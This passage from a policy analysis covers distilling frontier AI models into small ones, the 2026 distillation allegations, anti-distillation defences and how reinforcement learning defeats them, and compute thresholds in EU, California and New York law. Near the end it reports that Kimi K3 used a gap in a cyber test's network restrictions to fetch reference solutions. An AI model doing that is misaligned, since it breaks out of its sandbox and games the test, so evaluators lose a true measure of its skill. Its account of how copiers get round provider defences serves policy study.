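The student is unchanged at α = 0 and starts untrained at α = 1 and β = 1. At α = 0.6, each parameter keeps 40% of its value, with some noise added. More damage removes more of the hidden skill but takes more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, this method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% of the computation and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data. Lee and colleagues report that the method also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, but hazardous biology is much harder to separate from ordinary biology than Korean is from English.

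Unlike the students in this kind of distillation, DeepSeek's started from models that had already been trained on trillions of tokens. Training on R1's traces did not push them to forget what they had learned, so even a teacher with no dangerous knowledge would have left in place any the students already had.

### Whether later training would fill the gaps

Neither study tested what happens when a developer releases a small model that never learned hazardous biology and someone else distils a strong model into it. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on biology text, and Lee and colleagues retrained theirs on the material that had been removed.

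If the traces cover only mathematics and code, the gap should mostly survive, because such traces contain few facts about biology. But the student would get better at using information it is given, as Qwen3 8B did with laboratory protocols. A filtered student with good reasoning and a search engine could therefore be more useful than its exam scores suggest, at least for published material.

If the traces cover biology, the teacher can supply the knowledge that the filter removed. The student would still need to be trained on each fact, whereas an unfiltered model may need only a few examples to bring out facts it has already stored. The experiments with Korean and arithmetic support this, since the clean models did relearn, but more slowly. How long a filtered student lags behind an unfiltered one would depend on how much relevant text the teacher will produce. Closed providers try to block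 the most dangerous answers, but harmless answers from the same field may also carry some of the knowledge.

The best evidence on harmless answers is the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, where such answers closed about 40% of the gap. The open model had ordinary pre-training, so the answers may have taught it new chemistry or merely brought out chemistry it had already learned. Repeating the experiment with a model pre-trained on filtered data would help to distinguish these explanations. If that model gained much less, withholding knowledge would be a real barrier to distillation. If it gained about as much, filtering would do little good while a strong teacher remained available.

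## Where the reasoning traces come from, and whether the supply can be limited

A developer of small models can get reasoning traces from a closed frontier model or from a large open one. If the large open model itself learned from a closed model, the closed model's reasoning can reach small models indirectly. In 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of using closed models to train their large open ones.

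### What each link needs

| Teacher and student | What the student's developer needs | Who can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier model to large open model | Outputs in bulk, a strong large base model and a big cluster of chips | The closed model's provider |
| Closed frontier model to small model | Outputs in bulk, a small base model and a modest computing budget | The closed model's provider |
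| Large open model to small model | The open weights, servers to run them, a small base model and a modest computing budget | Nobody, after the release |

The step from a closed model to a large open one takes the most resources. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can obtain and how much computing power the developer has for training.

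Distilling a large open model into a small one is cheap, costing roughly $13,000 for DeepSeek's data and the training of a 32B student. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning suggests that a large open model can become a good teacher without copying a closed model's traces.

### Why R1 was a convenient teacher

Before R1, the obvious teacher for reasoning was OpenAI's o1. But OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, and its terms prohibited them from training competing models on its outputs. R1 showed its full reasoning trace. DeepSeek explicitly allowed distillation and released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it.

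Because R1's weights were public, developers could run it on rented servers and generate as many traces as they could afford. They didn't need an account that DeepSeek could close. FutureHouse's chemistry model and the 7B flaw-finding model were both trained partly on R1's traces.

The strongest open teachers of 2026 include Moonshot's Kimi K3, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is older and weaker, but its Apache 2.0 licence is about as permissive as R1's. Anyone who runs an open reasoning model can read its traces in full. A licence can restrict what a law-abiding company does with them, but the developer can't monitor a model running on someone else's hardware.

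American companies also train models on data from Chinese open models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its model Inkling.

### The allegations of 2026

The most detailed allegations came in February, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude models, in breach of its terms of service. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* reported on a letter to senators and White House officials in which Anthropic made a larger allegation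 against Alibaba, involving almost 25,000 accounts between April and June. Alibaba had no comment.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Abilities it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
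| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning as an agent |

Most of this alleged copying concerned coding and tool use, where R1 had improved little over DeepSeek's ordinary model. Anthropic says it identified the first three companies with high confidence from technical records and, in some cases, from what other firms had seen, but its post does not include those records. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 analysis by the American think tank SCSP, treats the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

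In April, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign actors of copying American models on a massive scale. According to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, he named no specific Chinese models in his memo and said the copies matched American systems on selected benchmarks.

In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

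China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. The report about Inkling gives the counter-accusation some support, but Kimi K2.5 is an open model, so training on its outputs is very different from using fraudulent accounts. xAI, a US company, has also learned from a closed rival. Elon Musk admitted in court that it had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

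Anthropic's complaint met little sympathy online. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that commentators pointed to the company's own data collection. In 2025, Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. This may affect who deserves sympathy, but it isn't evidence about whether the copying happened or how much it helped.

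### How much the copied outputs contributed

The agencies' list of American models does not explain where R1's reasoning came from. It names 12 models from which DeepSeek allegedly distilled data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5, which came out that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September. Later versions of DeepSeek's models could have learned from some of the listed models, but the only ones that predate the original R1 belong to the GPT-4 family, and those do not write long reasoning traces. OpenAI's o1 is not on the list. DeepSeek may still have used American outputs to improve R1 in other ways.

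The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card in June 2026, and government testers published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. Moonshot is therefore very unlikely to have used Fable's outputs before the last weeks of training, although those weeks can matter a good deal for skills such as coding.

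If Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges were as long as DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples, they would contain about 154 billion tokens. That is only 0.4% of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen3, but 36 times the size of the set DeepSeek used for all six of its student models. Nobody outside the companies knows how long the exchanges were or how many were used in training. The data could not have replaced pre-training, but there was easily enough to affect how a model reasons and uses tools.

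The 150,000 exchanges that DeepSeek allegedly had with Claude would equal less than a fifth of DeepSeek's own fine-tuning set. The count may understate their value, because Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning.

The history of the gap between American and Chinese models gives another reason for doubt. SCSP reads the following approximate gaps from a chart of Epoch AI's combined index:

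- September 2023: 26 points
- January 2025: 3 points
- November 2025: 9 points

Most of the catching up therefore happened before or around the start of the alleged campaigns, and the gap grew while they were under way. But the campaigns may have begun earlier than anyone noticed, and the gap might have grown even more without them. Even SCSP, which wants the US to protect its lead, says that benchmarks cannot separate Chinese companies' own progress from gains due to distillation.

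Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but it does not measure the effect. It also has a stake in the answer, because it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and uses the allegations to argue that rapid Chinese progress does not mean the restrictions are failing.

### Hiding the trace

Providers can make copying harder by hiding the full reasoning trace. According to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), GPT, Claude and Gemini models return only a summary of their reasoning with their answers. Hiding the trace also deprives honest users of useful information. A full trace gives them some insight into how the model reached its answer, as *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) points out, and can show where the reasoning behind a wrong answer failed.

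Javaheri and colleagues tested how much protection the summaries provide. They trained one copy of a 3B Llama model on material derived from a teacher's summaries and answers, and another on the teacher's full traces. The copy trained on the summary-based material did worse at first, but after both copies were trained with reinforcement learning on math problems, they scored about the same on the harder tests. The results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. The researchers also tried Gemini Flash 3.6, but had no full traces from it for comparison. They reported the results to the companies behind all three teachers, which approved publication.

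Reinforcement learning can make up for imperfect traces because it needs only an occasional success. If mediocre traces raise a student's chance of solving a problem from 1% to 10% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds rises from 15% to 81%. The student is still wrong nine times out of ten, so a test straight after distillation would make the defence look effective, even though the student can now learn from most of its problems through reinforcement learning.

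These students had at most 3 billion parameters, the tests covered only mathematics, and the closed teachers were not the companies' best models. Results may differ for larger students and for tasks that use tools. Still, earlier studies of defences had all stopped at distillation, while developers usually go on to train the student with reinforcement learning.

### Altering outputs so that they teach less

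Another approach is to leave the trace visible but make it worse training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed the best-known method, which chooses each word partly for its effect on a student (Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*). The provider doesn't know which model the copier will train, so it uses a small stand-in. For every possible next token, it estimates how much one training step on that token would raise the stand-in's error on a set of test problems. It then adjusts the teacher's probabilities:

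new probability ∝ teacher's probability × e^(λ × rise in the stand-in's error)

The constant λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a 60% chance, "hence" 30% and all other words together 10%. If λ times the rise in error is −1 for "so", +1 for "hence" and zero for the rest, "hence" goes up to 72% and "so" drops to 19%. A reader would hardly notice one such change, but thousands of them can add up to a trace that misleads a student.

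Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek's 7B student as the teacher, a 3B Qwen model as the stand-in and a 3B Llama model as the student. With the defence on, the teacher still solved 70% of the problems, but training on its traces left the student worse than before. Making the teacher's choices more random harmed the student as much only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

The altered traces can be unpleasant to read. *Hiding in Plain Sight* reports broken grammar, nonsensical words and endless repetition, which also help a copier recognise the traces. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found traces that switched into another language even though the question was in English. The final answers could still be right, so measuring only the teacher's accuracy misses some of the harm to users. However, *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that strong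 protection often lowers accuracy noticeably as well.

Reinforcement learning weakens this defence as well. Javaheri and colleagues applied the defence at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%, and trained a student with half a billion parameters on each set of traces. At the two milder strengths, the student almost caught up with one trained on unaltered traces once both had been through reinforcement learning. It also beat a model trained only with reinforcement learning, so even the damaged traces helped. The strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, but only because the teacher had become so inaccurate. The researchers think even a 10% loss of accuracy would probably be too much for a commercial provider.

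Rewriting a finished trace avoids some of these drawbacks. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) observes that student models give low probabilities to a teacher's remarks to itself, so these remarks make up a large share of the training signal even though they carry little of the reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the remarks and putting each conclusion before its working keeps the information for human readers but has only a limited effect on student models.

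Ma and colleagues had a second language model rewrite the teacher's traces to make them less useful for training. They report that this reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. Stronger students lost more. This is the most promising result for honest users, but the students were trained only by supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the damage would last after reinforcement learning.

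The same rewriting can plant a watermark, an unusual association that the student picks up and the provider can later test for. Ma and colleagues detected theirs with almost no false alarms. A watermark can help prove copying, which would settle some of the disputes of 2026. But the proof comes after the student has been trained, and perhaps after its developer has released the weights.

### Detecting copiers and checking customers

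A single request from someone copying a model can look like one from a researcher, so providers look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic looks for accounts that act together and for large volumes of repetitive prompts that target one narrow ability. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the security agencies' advice includes watching for accounts that run around the clock without the pauses of a human user.

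Javaheri and colleagues conclude from the public reports that existing detection systems probably recognise distillation campaigns only in hindsight. Anthropic says that it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but that the campaign produced over 13 million exchanges. Copiers can also train on conversations bought from third-party services, according to Tom's Hardware. Those conversations came from legitimate users, so checking accounts would not reveal the copying.

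Even an accurate detector can flag many honest customers. Suppose 25,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to copiers, and the detector flags 90% of these and 1% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 copiers and almost 100,000 honest customers. If the provider asks flagged customers to prove who they are, most of them lose a little time and privacy. But the agencies also suggest limiting the depth of reasoning for suspected copiers, or sending them to a weaker model without telling them. An honest customer would then get worse answers and would not know to complain.

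Identity checks also burden some users more than others. Anthropic has tightened verification for education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which include many of the people least able to wait or to pay other providers' full prices.

Blocking a whole field is simpler. Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering cyber security questions, and Javaheri and colleagues cite a report by the company that this block defeated a rival's attempt to distil the model's cyber skills. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and only one of them, a case of distillation, involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Blocking a field protects the capabilities that matter most for misuse and inconveniences only the customers who work in that field. But it is a serious loss for security professionals,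 because they also lose the model's help with defence.

### Whether protection only buys time

The main objection to all these defences is that the best open models trail closed ones by only months. The developer of a small model who can't copy the newest closed model can wait for an open model to reach the same level and copy that instead. Summaries, altered traces and identity checks on the closed model then no longer matter.

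Developers of small models may not need to wait, because small models often learn at least as much from a somewhat weaker teacher as from the strongest one. An open teacher also allows on-policy distillation. Someone training a 7B model on mathematics loses little by using an open model from a few months ago. Protecting closed models has more effect on developers of large open models, because larger models can learn more from a frontier model.

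The objection assumes that open models would keep up without closed teachers. Suppose they trail by five months now and would trail by nine if they could no longer copy. Perfect protection against copying would then delay every later step, including the small models, by four months. If open developers could reach the same level just as quickly through reinforcement learning, protection would cause no delay. R1-Zero and the narrowing of the gap before 2025 suggest that they can get far by themselves, but the large volume of alleged copying in coding and tool use suggests that they still find closed teachers useful. We can't tell from either observation how many months the copying saves.

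Whether the supply of reasoning traces can be limited probably depends on the field. In mathematics, many open models can serve as teachers and a program can check the answers, so restricting closed models' traces can achieve little. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, the leading American models often gained full control of the target, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 never did. As long as that gap lasts, closed models have skills that no tested open model can teach, and refusing to demonstrate those skills helps limit their spread.

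Chemistry is harder to protect this way because, as Kaunismaa and colleagues found, a student model can learn from answers that look harmless. To prevent this, a provider would have to withhold much ordinary chemistry from its customers, and the protection would last only until an open model could teach the same material.

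## What this means for rules aimed at the newest and largest models

A provider can only try to protect its own model from copying, but lawmakers can place duties on every developer of a powerful model. They first need a way to tell which models are powerful, and the EU, California and New York all use the amount of computation that went into training.

### How the laws select models

The EU's AI Act sets two tiers of duties for providers, the companies that develop models and put them on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. The Act presumes that a model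 trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The 10²⁵ line creates only a presumption. The Commission can designate a model trained with less computation, and a provider can argue that a model above the line is not among the most advanced. The provider can't base that argument on its safeguards. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission intends to apply the Act.

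California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the count includes both initial training and later fine-tuning, and the law focuses on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It is meant to prevent catastrophes, such as a model contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage.

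Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York's RAISE Act changed a good deal between the version the legislature passed in 2025 and the final law. The earlier version covered some distilled models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

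| | As passed in 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Model distilled from a frontier model | Covered if its computing cost exceeds $5 million | No separate rule |
| Developers covered | Those that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |

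Even the 2025 version would not have covered DeepSeek's students. Training the 32B student cost less than $3,000 by the earlier estimate, and its teacher, R1, was not a frontier model as the bill defined one. It is less clear whether the $5 million limit applied to the cost of the distillation alone or of the whole model. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) applies it to the technique, while Hunton applies it to the resulting model. On Hunton's reading, the cost of pre-training the student's base model might also count. At $2 per chip-hour, that cost is about $4.8 million, just under the limit.

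The definition of distillation would also have caused disputes. Skadden reports that the term meant a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". On-policy distillation, in which the teacher model scores the student's output, is arguably not supervised learning. It is also unclear whether a student that nearly matches its teacher in mathematics but trails far behind in science has "similar" capabilities.

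The clause would mainly have affected a large company that distilled its own frontier model into a cheaper product. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* concludes that the final law excludes distilled models. That is true of small ones, but a distilled model that itself took more than 10²⁶ operations to train would presumably still be covered.

### Where a distilled student falls

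The table compares the lines with two figures for DeepSeek's 32B student. The distillation run took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Including the pre-training of the student's base model, the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Line | FLOP | Compared with the distillation run | Compared with the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 50 times higher | 35 times lower |
| EU, one-third rule for this base model | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 600 times higher | – |
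| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 5,000 times higher | 3 times higher |
| California and New York, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 50,000 times higher | 29 times higher |

The European Commission expects someone who modifies another company's model to become a provider, with duties of their own, only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so this one-third rule amounts to comparing training tokens. Alibaba trained the base model on about 18 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to use more than 6 trillion to become a provider, and DeepSeek fine-tuned it on about 10 billion.

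If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a third of 10²³ FLOP instead for an ordinary model. That is still about 17 times the compute used in the student's distillation run.

The Commission chose a third of the original computation because it expects that much extra training to change a model significantly. But DeepSeek's student scored 15 points higher on GPQA Diamond than Alibaba's chat version of the same base model, after extra training that used less than 0.1% of the original computation. The one-third figure is only an indicator. The underlying question is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, so the Commission could treat a distilled model as new. This seems unlikely, since the Commission's *General FAQ* describes cases in which modifiers become providers as exceptional.

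Some large open models also fall near or below the lines. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives Beam's size as 23.4 billion active parameters and its pre-training data as 23.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than for the 32B base model. Reflection then ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 newer chips for four weeks. If each chip ran at only the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second assumed earlier for an H800, this stage took another 10²⁵ FLOP. Beam's total would then be just above the EU's line and about a seventh of the American one, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

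### Whether the teacher's computation should count

In the EU, the computation used to generate reasoning traces, including discarded attempts, counts towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for the student model only if the traces are not public. The teacher's own training is excluded. DeepSeek's 5,000 chip-hours of data generation would add at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is negligible next to the base model's pre-training. Public traces are exempt because, as the European Commission notes, they may be impossible to tell from other public text. A developer can therefore lower its count slightly by publishing its traces, which also makes the teacher's skills easier for others to copy.

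There is a reasonable case for counting the computation spent on the teacher. Lawmakers use computation because it usually goes with capability, and part of a student's capability comes from the teacher's computation. Leaving it out may also create a loophole, because a company could train an enormous model, keep it in-house and sell only its students in the EU. The guidelines leave some doubt about whether this would work, because they also treat later development by the same provider as part of one model's life. The Californian law would still cover such a company, since it applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model.

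But counting all of the teacher's training computation toward the student's total would treat very different students alike. DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which does only slightly better than guessing on graduate-level science, would have the same amount added as the 70B one, and so would a model trained on a single riddle. The student's developer also often can't find out how much computation was used to train a closed teacher. And the teacher may itself have learned from other models' text, so it isn't clear where the counting should stop.

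Adding the teacher's training computation to the student's would not have changed the outcome for R1's students. DeepSeek's published figures for R1's base model, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the 32B student's own total brings this to about 7 × 10²⁴, still below the EU's systemic-risk line. Distillation weakens the link between computation and capability, and counting the teacher's computation doesn't restore it. It would make more sense to treat heavy use of a frontier teacher as a reason to test the student.

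### The three claims

The claim that the newest large model reaches a hazardous capability first has held up best of the three claims about where danger lies. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) confirms that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack. Two closed models were also the first to solve the harder Zero Energy network.

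The claim needs two qualifications. First, a dangerous jump in capability can come from an update to an existing model. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and became the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower. Anyone who watches only for new releases could miss such a change. Second, small specialist models can beat larger general ones at narrow tasks. FutureHouse's 24B chemistry model and the 7B flaw-finding model each did so, although the larger models were not the newest. If a hazardous skill is narrow and a program can check the results, a small specialist might acquire it before the largest models do, and no compute threshold would flag it.

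The claim that only the newest large model could complete The Last Ones was out of date within four months. By late July, four publicly available closed models and the open Kimi K3 had completed it. NIST comments that such successes are no longer limited to a few models. However, the best closed models were still far ahead of every open model tested at turning known flaws into working attacks.

More recent results suggest that the gap is small on some tasks. In November 2026, the security company A Security tested seven models on web applications with planted flaws. The open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, compared with 86% for the best closed model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, not Anthropic, and included GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on Zero Energy.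 A Security's software divided the work into 100 leads, so the models did not have to plan a whole attack.

A test by the company Vals on simulated corporate networks did require several steps. According to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 81% for a cyber model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners. These models, too, are probably too large to run on a home computer.

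Restricting the newest large model is therefore enough only until an unrestricted model catches up. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests by AISI and its American counterpart. But the laws mostly require developers to assess risks, publish information and report incidents, which can be worthwhile even if the capability later spreads.

### How long a warning lasts

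The researchers Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that as costs fall, more people can afford any given capability, and whoever spends the most can afford a better one than before. If the cost of a capability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that costs $300 million today would cost $100 million next year and less than $4 million after four years. But a company that still spent $300 million next year would get a model that would cost $900 million today. The biggest spenders therefore tend to encounter new hazards first, even while older capabilities spread.

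Testing a few leading models can provide early warning of what thousands of smaller ones may be able to do later. For a distilled model, this warning depends on somebody having tested its teacher model for the relevant skill.

A warning is also useful only for a limited time. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer." She argues that governments should use it to prepare, because stopping the spread altogether would require ever wider controls as costs fall. AISI also treats the lag of open models as time to prepare.

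Supporters of tighter control can reply that a few months is too short to prepare defences. A software maker can often fix a flaw in weeks, but a hospital may run an outdated system for years. If a defence takes three years to build, seven months' warning isn't enough, and slowing the spread may look worthwhile despite serious drawbacks.

Supporters of adaptation can answer that controls on the largest models wouldn't provide those three years either, because other developers would train models to the same level and publish the weights. To prevent that, a government would have to control many more developers, eventually including start-ups, universities and people who rent a few chips, and other governments would have to do the same. These controls would also reduce the benefits of open models for privacy and research.

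Preparation is probably more promising in cyber security, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, than in biology, where no software update can remove people's vulnerability to disease. In both fields, the time defenders have to prepare before small open models gain a capability also depends on when they learn about it. If small open models catch up four months after a frontier model's release, giving testers and software makers access two months before the release gives them six months to prepare instead of four. Requiring frontier developers to report new capabilities can therefore give defenders more time without restricting anyone.

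### One timeline

Mythos Preview's success in April 2026 allows a rough test of the estimated lags. The table uses AISI's cyber lag for large open models and Epoch AI's general lag for models that fit on one consumer graphics card.

| Class of model | Lag behind the frontier | Projected date | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large open models | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 | Kimi K3 completed one run in ten in July |
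| Models for a consumer card | 6 to 12 months | October 2026 to April 2027 | No published AISI result |

Both lags are measured from the frontier, so adding them would be wrong. It would mean starting the small models' lag only when a large open model had succeeded, which would put the consumer date between February and November 2027.

Kimi K3 arrived slightly ahead of the projection. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot has since published them. The timing is a mild surprise because AISI had warned that its lag estimate might not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

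However, the result depends on what counts as catching up. One success in ten runs meets a lenient standard, but Kimi K3 had not caught up if the standard is success in most runs, which the best closed models had reached by July.

It is too early to judge the projection for small models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 70 times the limit for a consumer card, so its success is weak evidence of what small models can do. The projected date of April 2027 may be too early, because Epoch AI's lag comes from general benchmarks, and in the Shanghai laboratory's tests small models did far worse at autonomous attacks than on exams.

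A direct test would be cheap. One run of The Last Ones with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, so ten runs with a 30-billion-parameter model should cost less than $460. If the model stalled early in all ten, the consumer lag in cyber security would clearly be longer than the general one.

Frontier models have since improved. AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. If the same lags hold from that date, large open models would match those results between April and July 2027, and models that run on a consumer card would do so between June and December 2027. Both dates would be earlier if counted from the closed models' releases. Costs at the frontier are also falling. According to Help Net Security, the median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

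### The argument from existing open models

When OpenAI released gpt-oss and Reflection released Beam, each company argued that its release would add little risk, partly because similar open models already existed.

For a single release, this argument is often sound. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one deprives honest users of it without protecting anyone. A developer that holds back may also lose users to rivals with weaker safeguards.

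The argument works less well as a rule for everyone, because of the small steps that Wallace and colleagues warned about. Ordinary testing can miss these steps. On an exam with a margin of error of ten points, three releases in a row could each score four points above the last. None of those gains would be significant, but together they would raise the best open score by 12 points. Developers that publish risk assessments also compare their models with a baseline set partly by developers that publish none.

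Equally capable models can also pose different risks. Reflection says that Beam needs only a third to a quarter of the computation of many models in its class to run. A model that needs less computation lets more people make more attempts, even if its scores are the same. A 30-billion-parameter model that equalled Kimi K3 would show no gain in a comparison of scores, but it would bring the capability from server clusters to home computers. A large open model can also add risk by being a better teacher than earlier ones.

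Developers could keep the useful part of the argument by comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model from two years earlier, as well as with today's best open model. They could also report what each model costs to run. The fixed baseline would show how much the series of releases had added in total, but it wouldn't settle which developer should have stopped, since each one may have added only a little.

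### Comparing the remedies

Testing an open model after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, gives a better picture of what attackers will have than testing the model as released. The developer of a large open model could also distil it into a smaller model that fits on a consumer graphics card, and test that too. Any large developer could afford to do this. The tests would show how well small models do at long attacks and laboratory problems, which is the evidence most clearly missing.

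But such a test covers only the methods available when it is run. Outsiders will also make many other student models, and few of those outsiders have the means or the motive to test them for worst-case misuse.

Thresholds based on capability would cover a dangerous student model however little computation its training used. The EU has partly adopted this approach, because the European Commission can designate individual models and add benchmarks to its criteria. But the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise. A small model that reached the 2026 frontier in 2027 might therefore fall outside the definition, even if it could do everything that caused concern in 2026. To cover such a model, lawmakers would need to set a fixed level of capability, such as completing The Last Ones in half of all attempts,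 which they could lower or raise as defences change.

Capability is also harder to establish than computation. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, but has to test the model to learn what it can do, and the tests can go wrong. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that in one cyber test, Kimi K3 used a gap in the test's network restrictions to fetch the reference solutions from the internet. Its score therefore didn't measure its skill at the task. Regulators also can't test every modified model that appears online. They could use computation, downloads or a known frontier teacher to choose which ones to test. Compute thresholds would then have a smaller role than they do now.

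Delaying the release of a model's weights gives defenders a chance to use the model before the weights become public. Kimi K3's open weights were planned for 11 days after launch, and the joint government assessment came out only four days before that date. A delay of several months would have given software makers time to use the model to look for flaws in their software. But one developer's delay helps only if no rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. It helps most with the first open model to reach a given capability. Delaying a small student model achieves little once its teacher is public, because others can cheaply train their own students from that teacher.

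Governments could also make some delays compulsory. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the US government to consider restricting open releases that involve unauthorised distillation, according to Business Standard. Both companies compete with the models that would be restricted. Such a rule would require proof of copying. A developer that reached the same capability without copying could still publish it, so the rule would protect the companies' work better than it would protect the public.

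Defenders can use the time before small open models catch up with a new frontier model to prepare, without needing control over anyone's model. Suppose they need two months with the frontier model to find the flaws in a widely used program, and the program's maker needs another month to write the fixes. That leaves organisations four months to install the fixes if open models take seven months to catch up, but only one month if they take four. Defenders therefore have to start when the frontier model appears, and they depend on the companies to give them access.

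Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took roughly this approach after the Zero Energy result. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned that frontier progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations" but cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended network, Help Net Security reports. This remedy has to be repeated with each new capability.

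In biology, preparation means work that takes longer, such as improving the screening of DNA orders and the speed of outbreak detection. Defenders may have more time there than the benchmark lags suggest, because misuse also requires practical laboratory skill, but nobody has measured how much more.
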